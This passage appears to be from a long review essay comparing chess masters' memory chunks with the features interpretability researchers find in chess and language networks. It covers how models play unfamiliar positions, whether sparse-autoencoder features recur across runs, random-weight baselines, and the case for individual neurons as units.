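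Chunks also seem to be tied to particular squares, as the mirror-image positions showed, while the feature for enemy knights works anywhere on the board. This is partly because the networks apply the same MLP weights to every square. But some features are tied to a region, such as one in Maia-3 for the squares b3, b6, f3 and f6 when no pawn supports them in the opening. Maia-3 also receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so one feature can apply to both colours, as a chunk could in MAPP.

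Part of the contrast may come from the different tasks people and networks were doing. The master had to put pieces back on a board, and remembering neighbouring pieces together helps with that. The networks have to choose or predict a move. Lin and colleagues found that the 100 features that most influenced BT4's first-choice move and the 100 that most influenced its second choice had only about 13 in common. In later layers, the influential features were increasingly on the squares where a move starts and ends. Features that help the network choose a particular move need not match the groups of pieces a player uses to remember the whole position.

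It is also possible that the networks represent castled kings and pawn chains with feature groups, which a list of single features would miss.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing a rule for each of the master's 77 chunks, as Lin and colleagues did for tactics, and searching for features or groups of features that match it with high precision and recall. For each match, they could then remove one piece at a time. If a feature for the castled king is active at strength 10 with all five pieces and 8 with any four, it probably adds up evidence from separate pieces. If its activity falls to nearly zero when any one piece is missing, it responds to the formation as a whole. Human chunks might lie in between, since players can recognise a familiar position with a piece out of place. The players would therefore need to take a corresponding test.

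## Do trained models also do worse on unfamiliar positions?

Scattering the pieces at random removes most of the advantage that strong players have in remembering a board. Researchers have tested trained models on similarly altered positions, usually asking for a good move instead of a copy of the position. The models also do worse when the position is unfamiliar, but not necessarily for the same reasons as people.

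### Openings, random moves and random pieces

Pleiss and colleagues gave language models 500 positions of each of three kinds. The first were common openings, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none appeared in the database. For the third, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions much like the random ones in the recall experiments.

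The models had to name the best move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured the *centipawn loss*, which is how much the move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn:

$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\ e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\ 1000\big)$$

Here $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the engine's evaluations before and after the move. A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss of 300 is like giving away a knight. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

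The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. (The GPT rows use moves written as a start and a target square, and the last two rows use ordinary chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both.)

| | Common openings | After random moves | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
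| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

Every model did best on common openings and worst on random positions. In random positions, even the legal moves chosen by the GPT models with little or no reasoning were on average no better than legal moves picked at random.

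Reasoning helped a great deal. With moderate effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets, and it used about five times as many tokens on a random position as on an opening. The gap between its losses on random positions and on openings was nearly two thirds smaller, in centipawns, than with minimal reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the ratio of the two losses rose from 16 to about 25, but it rose because hardly any loss remained on the openings.

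### How much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity?

The player to move was also in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check has to deal with it immediately. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others, so almost all of its illegal moves in random positions came when it was in check. Other models had trouble without checks too. When GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% in random positions.

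Claude's figure is also partly due to the length limit that Pleiss and colleagues set on answers. On 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude reached that limit, usually before it had given a legal move. Excluding those answers lowers its share of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%.

Some of the positions were probably also harder to play well. The chess engine Leela made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns depending on the kind of position.

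The models also received each position as a line of text that lists the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. Tokenizers tend to split common strings into a few long tokens and unusual ones into many short tokens. This can be seen as a kind of chunking of the notation rather than the chess position. Pleiss and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to the drop.

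They also had no results showing whether people's moves get worse when familiar chunks are missing. They consider the illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a person with enough time can test a move against them. They cite an experiment in which players looked for checks on boards that showed letters instead of piece symbols, and both novices and experts made errors less than 1% of the time. But that experiment changed how the pieces looked, not how they were arranged, and the players could see a board. A person working from a line of text might well overlook a check.

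### Newer models

The newest model in this study came out in February 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, but not all of them are much better at chess. The chessbenchllm leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates GPT-6 Astra at 1996, Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 (from only 11 games), and the older Gemini 3 Flash, with medium reasoning, at 1866.

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on an unfamiliar task instead of unfamiliar boards. The model had to work backwards from a position to the moves that led to it. It failed in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one case it rejected a game of 45 single moves as impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop, although the bishop could have passed before the pawn arrived.

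Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks partly based on the model's failures, so these numbers don't estimate how often it fails at such problems in general. The example does suggest that the model has trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising a strange arrangement of pieces.

### Networks that learned only chess

General language models may have seen relatively little chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on chess alone, to predict Stockfish's choice of move in about 500 million positions. They removed from the training data every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on others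 even further from ordinary play.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

(Chess960 is a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game.)

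The network almost always made legal moves in positions unlike those it was trained on, so trained networks do not inevitably make many illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. The quality of its moves declined more than their legality. The Chess960 figure exaggerates this decline because many first moves are about equally good. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best in 88.8% of those positions.

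Mészáros and colleagues also let the network play full games, which gives a rough comparison with people. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at standard chess but fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, against people and programs, its rating was 1550 at standard chess and 1571 at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, and so lose about as much as the network does when the back row changes. This explanation is plausible, but the two ratings come from different pools of players. The network was better than 48.5% of players in the standard pool and 42.9% in the Chess960 pool.

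In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of another 270-million-weight chess network to recognise six concepts, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight on a secure square in enemy territory). For standard chess, they used an existing collection of labelled positions. For Chess960, experts labelled 240 positions from games between strong players, so the pieces had already moved from their unusual starting squares.

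The most accurate kind of probe was right 82% of the time on standard positions, averaged over the six concepts. The same probes averaged 74% on Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues describe drops of 10–20%, but in their results accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe.

The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. But the poor results on Chess960 could also come from the probes, which may have learned peculiarities of the standard collection. Probes trained on Chess960 positions did no better, averaging 72%, but they had far fewer examples to learn from. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network represents outposts poorly in Chess960 or the probes fail to find them.

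Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, questioned whether good puzzle scores show that a model understands chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a small network with 25 million weights, only on positions paired with the best move. On 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, a version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found a correct move 81.7% of the time. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, did so 27.9% of the time.

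Another version of KinGPT was trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. It found a correct move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. That version had only about 55,000 training positions, roughly 1/240 as many as the puzzle version, so it may have done badly because it learned too little chess rather than because its skill failed to transfer from games to puzzles.

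Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT's success shows that a narrow network can score well on puzzles, which makes those scores weak evidence of broad understanding. But its success does not show that the larger models solve puzzles the same way. Tang also did not test scrambled boards, and the puzzles KinGPT solved came from the same collection as the ones it was trained on.

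### Playing like a weak player

A network trained on human games might play badly in strange positions for another reason. It is trained to predict the next move, and strange positions tend to come from weak players' games, so a bad move would often be the correct prediction.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gives good evidence that trained models also do worse on unfamiliar positions. Karvonen played his network, which had learned from written records of games, against Stockfish at its weakest setting. The network won 69.6% of the points from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Random moves can leave either side far ahead, but that would pull a score of 70% towards 50%, not down to 17%.

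Karvonen then averaged the network's activations over games between strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to its activations during play. This *skill vector* raised the score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, which recovered half of what the network had lost. From the normal starting position it added less than three percentage points. A probe trained to tell strong players from weak ones also classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as weak play.

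So about half of the drop seems to come from the network's estimate of the players' skill, not from an inability to handle the position. Recall experiments with scrambled boards don't have this problem, since nobody expects a master to remember fewer pieces because the players seem weak.

Imitation cannot explain all the results above. Weak players' recorded games contain only legal moves, so imitating them would not produce illegal ones. Mészáros and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's choices, so imitating weak players cannot explain why it would choose worse moves in strange positions. To test how much imitation matters in networks trained on human games, researchers could fix Maia-3's rating setting at a high value and measure how much of the drop remains.

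### Choosing a move is not recalling a board

None of these experiments tests memory for a position. Pleiss and colleagues' models had the whole board in the prompt while they chose a move, so nothing like short-term memory limited them.

The closest human comparison is Holding and Reynolds's experiment with random positions, in which stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker players but still chose better moves.

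The results for the GPT models are mixed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 beat GPT-3.5 by 593 centipawns on common openings but by only 151 on random positions, similar to the way chess masters' lead in recall shrinks. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 led by 639 on openings and 703 on random positions. The cap of 1,000 distorts both comparisons because GPT-3.5 was close to the worst possible score.

### What a recall test for a network would need

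A network that can keep the whole board available will copy it perfectly, whether or not it recognises anything. A recall test therefore has to force the position through a narrow channel, and a short list of numbers is not necessarily narrow. Suppose each side has a king, a queen, two rooks, a bishop, a knight and six pawns. If we ignore the rules about where pawns can stand, the number of ways to place these 24 pieces is

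$$\binom{64}{24}\times\frac{24!}{6!\,6!\,2!\,2!} \approx 2^{116}$$

so a random position takes about 116 bits to record. A list of 64 numbers at the common precision of 32 bits each has room for 2,048. The experimenter would have to add noise or charge the network for the information it stores.

Game and random positions should also have the same number of pieces, and in the random ones the pieces should be scattered over the whole board. About half of the 116 bits record which squares are occupied, and the rest record which piece is on each.

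The test also needs a baseline that sees nothing and guesses a typical position. *RePAIR* (2026), which trained a network to fill in hidden parts of chess games, notes that a small part of the context reveals much of the rest. One could score only what the network adds to the guess:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pieces correct} - \text{pieces guessed}}{\text{pieces on the board} - \text{pieces guessed}}$$

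If a network places 20 of 25 pieces correctly and the baseline places 11, the score is (20 − 11)/(25 − 11), or 0.64. The baseline of 11 is based on de Groot's finding that a person could guess about 44% of the pieces. On a random board, if the network places 8 pieces correctly and the baseline places 2, the score is (8 − 2)/(25 − 2), or 0.26.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one trained list of numbers can make a language model reproduce as many as 1,568 tokens of text, and nearly 800 tokens of random words. It makes a similar correction for text by measuring how much information the list adds beyond what the model could predict alone. But *Progressive Cramming* (2026) suggests that such a list can work by steering the model through one exact output, without storing information that the model can use flexibly. Researchers could check for this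 in chess by also testing whether the model can identify which pieces are under attack.

The study that comes closest for chess is by Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*. They trained networks to compress a board into 64 numbers and then rebuild it. Training minimised

$$L = D + \beta R$$

where $D$ measures the errors in the rebuilt board, $R$ measures the information stored, and $\beta$ sets the price of storing it. To imitate different levels of skill, they used between 0.1% and 90% of about 250,000 positions from online games. Networks with more training rebuilt game positions much better and random positions only slightly better, as in the human data.

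The match is impressive for such a simple network, but the test meets only some of the requirements. It had no baseline for guessing. Nagy and colleagues made random positions by shuffling pieces among the occupied squares, so half of what a network had to store still came from a real game. Recall also stayed imperfect when they lowered $\beta$ further, and they attribute this to limits in how the network encodes and decodes a board. Some errors on random boards may therefore come from poor encoding rather than from having too few numbers (64) to store the position.

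The least skilled network was also an unusual novice, because it trained on about 40 random boards for each real one. Nagy and colleagues added 10,000 random boards to every network's training, and this network had only about 250 game positions.

Even a better version of this experiment would not show what the network had stored, because any system that compresses boards efficiently will use less capacity for arrangements that are common in its training data. This is true whether it encodes boards as groups of pieces or in some other way.

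## Are chunks and features real units or products of the method?

Researchers infer chunks and features rather than observing them directly. A psychologist infers chunks from a player's pauses and must choose how long a pause has to be to count as a boundary. An interpretability researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder's dictionary will hold, and training produces a dictionary of that size whether or not the network represents that many things. Both procedures could produce units that reflect the researcher's choices more than the player or the network.

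If chunks and features are real units, they should still appear when the method used to find them changes. They should be absent, or at least different, where no learning has taken place. They should also predict something beyond the data used to find them. Neither chunks nor features pass all three tests easily.

### Other ways of finding chunks

The size of a chunk depends heavily on the apparatus. When Gobet and Clarkson tested the same masters with a screen and with real pieces, the largest chunks were about twice as big on the screen. The boundaries between chunks seem to vary less. Gobet and Simon review several experiments that looked for these boundaries without the two-second rule.

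Chi asked players to draw lines around the groups they saw in a diagram of a position. In the recall task, players took an average of about 3 seconds to place a piece from a new group and about 1.5 seconds to place another piece from the same group. The two-second rule's cutoff falls between these averages, although the players drew their lines without being timed. Some of the groups overlapped, which the rule cannot detect because it assigns each piece to only one chunk.

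Freyhoff, Gruber and Ziegler also had players divide positions into groups. Masters' groups averaged 3.6 pieces and class B players' groups averaged 2.7, both somewhat more than the averages in Chase and Simon's recall task. The players then split their groups into smaller ones and combined them into larger ones, and the masters' groups were bigger at every level. If chunks are nested in this way, a master's chunks may have no single correct size.

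Gold and Opwis looked at which pieces players tended to get right or wrong together, rather than at drawings or timing, and found clusters such as castled kings, pawn chains and back-row pieces. This is probably the most independent check, because it doesn't depend on the order in which players put the pieces back.

Pauses might also mislead because people slow down as they recall more items. A late pause could look like a chunk boundary when the player was only running out of things to remember. Gobet and Simon tested this by defining chunks by the relations between pieces rather than by pauses. Over 30 pieces, the intervals within chunks grew by about half, while those between chunks doubled. Slowing down therefore doesn't explain the boundaries, although a fixed limit of two seconds may split some chunks late in a reconstruction.

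### Training the same autoencoder twice

The simplest way to check whether features are products of the method is to train the autoencoder again from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose did this for one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

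An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner whether they matched encoder directions or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the features met these criteria.

Chance cannot explain the matches, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in this model's 768-dimensional layers would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature. But many features depended on the random values that training started from. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

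Some of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret, so a convincing label does not guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

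Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that had a match. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

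| Network studied | Features in the dictionary | Features that recur in another run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, earlier studies cited by Paulo and Belrose | Fewer than 32,768 | Over 90% |
| GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | About 75% |
| Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 | 30% |

These figures come from different networks, layers and types of autoencoder, so dictionary size can't explain all the differences. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less even within a single network. Longer training increased agreement, and autoencoders with a penalty on activity agreed more than those with the TopK rule. The researcher's settings therefore affect how reproducible the features are.

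Removing the stable features in GPT-2 also did much more damage than removing the unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones.

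The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but those from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Suppose one run finds four directions at right angles to one another, and another run finds four directions that are each an equal mixture of the first four, with different signs. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature counts as shared, yet both sets cover the same four-dimensional region. In such a case the region is a property of the network, but the choice of four directions to describe it is a product of the autoencoder. A chess player who always remembered the same twelve pieces but grouped them differently each time would present a similar problem.

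Gerasimov and colleagues then built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to recur, and trained the new dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and scored about the same on a standard set of tests. They also describe other remedies, such as tying features to examples from the data or training on text the language model wrote itself.

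Selecting features for their stability makes autoencoders more dependable, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining features are the network's own units, because the selection itself produces a more stable set. The brief training also made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction. Good reconstruction doesn't establish that the features are the network's own units either, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder's features may not be reproducible even when the autoencoder functions well.

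### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

A small dictionary might contain one feature for checks by the queen, while a larger one has separate features for checks along rows, columns and diagonals. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

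Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". If the network represents these two properties as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 for "lion", an autoencoder could represent the word with two features whose activities add up to 2. It could also use a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activity of 1.41. The sparsity rule favours the second solution. The L feature is still useful for "lamp" and "letter", so it ends up representing words that begin with L, except "lion".

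Splitting and absorption could both explain why some features in the chess network Leela are inactive in so many cases that fit their labels. Lin and colleagues attribute this to splitting. One of their features was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's king, so its label had a precision of 100%. But it was active on only 8.6% of such squares. The label must leave out some further condition, and that condition might be different in another dictionary.

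In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested in two ways whether any dictionary size avoids these problems and produces a complete list of the network's basic units.

To test whether small dictionaries are complete, researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the reconstruction, so they must have captured information that the smaller dictionary had missed.

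Leask and colleagues tested whether the features in large dictionaries are basic by training another autoencoder on the dictionary's own directions. Many features were combinations of simpler ones. Likewise, in the made-up chess dictionary described earlier, the feature for a castled king with a pawn chain was 0.6 of the castled-king direction plus 0.8 of the pawn-chain direction. A dictionary may therefore be incomplete if it is small and contain compounds if it is large. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units by another method or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

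Changing the dictionary is only partly like changing the apparatus in a chess experiment. Using a screen instead of a wooden board changed how the pieces were grouped, but players remembered about as many of them. A larger dictionary also regroups what a smaller one has found, but it picks up information that the smaller one missed as well.

### What the methods find where nothing has been learned

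In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem, since several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

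In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which words in a text activated each feature.

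The features of the random models often scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially in the larger ones. Features could still fail the test. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh set of random numbers each time a word appeared, its scores fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights still responds to the same word in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "lion" in a network that has learned nothing about lions. The feature's label will be accurate, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned.

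The trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of words that activated each feature. In the trained models, this variety increased in later layers, as we would expect if features there represented more abstract things. In the random models, features in every layer stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores for labels are not enough, and recommend comparing features with those from a random network and measuring how abstract they are.

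Chess researchers face much the same problem with the two-second rule. When Gobet and Simon's players copied random positions, the largest group averaged 6.3 pieces at every skill level, although such boards contain few familiar formations. In the recall task, the average was 4.6. The masters' largest groups on game positions, at 16.8 pieces, are therefore impressive only because they are far larger than those the rule finds on random boards.

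The relations between pieces are also a poor test of learning. In Gobet and Simon's experiment, the time between placing two pieces in a chunk depended on whether they were close together and shared a colour or type. Knowing whether one piece attacked or defended the other did not improve predictions of that time. Gong and colleagues' non-players grouped pieces in much the same way, so only the difference between strong and weak players on the same positions shows that practice has enlarged the groups.

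The features found in trained and random networks may differ more for chess than for language. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and others in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained chess network than in one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a concept such as a knight fork may be more common in chess positions than a particular concept is in text.

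### The case for individual neurons

Studying the network's neurons directly would avoid the problems caused by the dictionary, but Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as natural units because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the original examples. When he improved the design of Inception v1 without changing its size or training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He attributes the original confusion to poor design and weak tools, not superposition.

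Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one, which then expanded. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

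These percentages also depend on the researcher's choices. Cammarata says they change with how far one looks into weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Splitting still occurs, too. In his experiments, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. But the network's designer fixes the number of neurons before training, and someone interpreting the network later cannot change it, which removes one source of doubt.

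Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a related case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They look at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common besides the name. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

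In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. These findings weaken the claim that neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted. Still, the neuron for "John" links two facts only because they share a name, so it is hard to say that it represents one thing, even though it has one effect.

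*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Both commented before Goodfire published its technical results.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a version of Qwen that sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If so few activations matter at any moment, people have fewer neurons to understand.

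inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. In a test of 23 models with the same 2.9% limit, larger models in each family of ordinary, single-network models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, that is a lot of neurons to read.

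Neurons may also be the right units in some parts of a network and features in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a transformer probably has little superposition in its MLP neurons, because overlapping signals would disrupt the calculation. She does expect it in the *residual stream*, the running total that carries information from one layer to the next. If she is right, researchers could study the MLPs through their neurons but would still need dictionaries for the residual stream.

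### Why did neurons do badly in Leela?

The evidence from chess doesn't fit easily with Cammarata's view. Chess players found Leela's neurons much less consistent than its transcoder features. The players didn't know which of the two they were rating, so a preference for features cannot explain the gap.

The difference might come from how researchers examined the neurons. Lin and colleagues' raters judged each neuron by the squares that activated it. The "John" neuron would also seem inconsistent by that standard, because its common purpose appears only in its output. A neuron in Leela might similarly respond to several kinds of position and support the same sort of move in all of them. The ratings would also look worse if they combined positive and negative activations that mean different things.

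Leela itself may also be different. It is much smaller than the language models in the recent studies, and according to Cammarata, neurons in smaller networks cover broader categories. A chess player might see no common pattern in a very broad category. Cammarata also found that design details made a large difference in image networks, but nobody has compared designs this way for chess networks.

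Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the raters how each neuron changes the scores of possible moves, with positive and negative activations separated. If the neurons' ratings rose close to those of the transcoder features, their low scores would have come mostly from the method. For now, the low scores are good evidence that Leela's neurons are hard to recognise from the squares that activate them, but only weak evidence that the neurons lack a clear function.

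### Do the units predict anything new?

Charness tested whether chunks could predict what people would remember easily. He presented the pieces of a position one at a time, about every 2.3 seconds. Players remembered most when he grouped the pieces by Chase and Simon's relations, less when he went column by column, and least when he used a random order. He chose the groups before the players recalled anything, so the groups could not have been created by pauses in their recall.

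Tigges and colleagues tried something similar with neurons. They gave a language model a description of each neuron and asked whether the neuron would be active in a passage of text. The model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. It could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

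The second result is more impressive because passages like these lie outside the examples used to find the description. Random text is an easy comparison, since almost any rough description of a neuron for password tools would rule out most of it. Passages that mention passwords without involving the tools would be a harder test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual material, such as gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Litman's test with pawn forks did this in chess, and it showed that the supposed fork detector was not a fork detector.

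Practical tasks offer another test if there is a simple method to compare with. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They are therefore useful when nobody has labelled examples. But a useful detector need not be a unit the network relies on, since a trained classifier can detect harmful text without corresponding to any single part of the network.

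### Which features have passed a comparable check?

The evidence for chunk boundaries was persuasive because pauses in one task and glances in another showed the same pattern, and chance could not explain the match. To check features in a comparable way, researchers would define them by one method and confirm them by another whose result does not follow from the definition.

GPT-2's stable features come closest to qualifying as real units. Gerasimov and colleagues selected them because their directions recurred across dictionaries, and then found that they contributed more to the model's predictions, which the definition of stability did not guarantee. But all 96 dictionaries came from the same kind of autoencoder, so the features may share its biases. In the chess research, Chi's drawings and Gold and Opwis's clusters involved a greater change of method.

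Some of the stable features might also appear in an untrained GPT-2, particularly those for single words. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights mostly produce features tied to a few words, so features for phrases or grammatical roles are more likely to be something the network has learned.

In Leela, the features with the best labels may be the least informative. The features for an enemy knight and for the player's own pawn matched their rules perfectly, but they are in the network's first layer, and Leela's input already encodes which piece is on each square. An autoencoder might well find them in a Leela with random weights. The features for a bishop's reach and for captures by pawns are more promising. They occur in later layers and depend on how several squares relate, and their labels still have 86% to 99% precision. Lin and colleagues also showed that blocking information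 about a bishop's reach made the network less likely to choose a checkmate.

Researchers could run both missing checks on all 21 of Lin and colleagues' labelled features. They would retrain the transcoders from several random starts, train another set on a copy of Leela with random weights, and look in each set for features that fit the same rules. Features for single pieces would probably appear in every set. If the feature for checkmate threats appeared in every set trained on the original Leela and in none trained on the random copy, the evidence that Leela had learned it would be stronger than its low recall of 10% suggests.

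## How does the formation of these units differ between a player and a network?

Comparing Leela with a copy that has random weights can show whether training produced a feature, but not when the feature appeared or what it developed from. To find that out, researchers examine versions of a network saved during training. They cannot save earlier versions of a chess player's memory, so the human side of the comparison relies mostly on programs such as EPAM and CHREST.

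### One chunk at a time, or every weight at once

When CHREST is shown an unfamiliar formation, it takes eight simulated seconds to store one new chunk and does not change the rest of its net. In gradient descent, each batch of examples changes nearly every weight slightly, and units develop from the accumulated changes rather than from a step that creates them.

This affects how rare formations are learned. Suppose 2,000 positions in a batch of 4,096 have a castled white king and one has an odd cluster of pieces. The network's loss is an average over the batch, so 2,000 positions push the weights towards handling the castled king and only one towards handling the cluster. CHREST, by contrast, can spend eight seconds on either formation.

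Networks also get far more practice. CHREST learned from several thousand positions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess only by playing against itself. Their version trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, about 4.1 billion positions including repeats. A person looking at one position every ten seconds without a break would need about 1,300 years to see as many.

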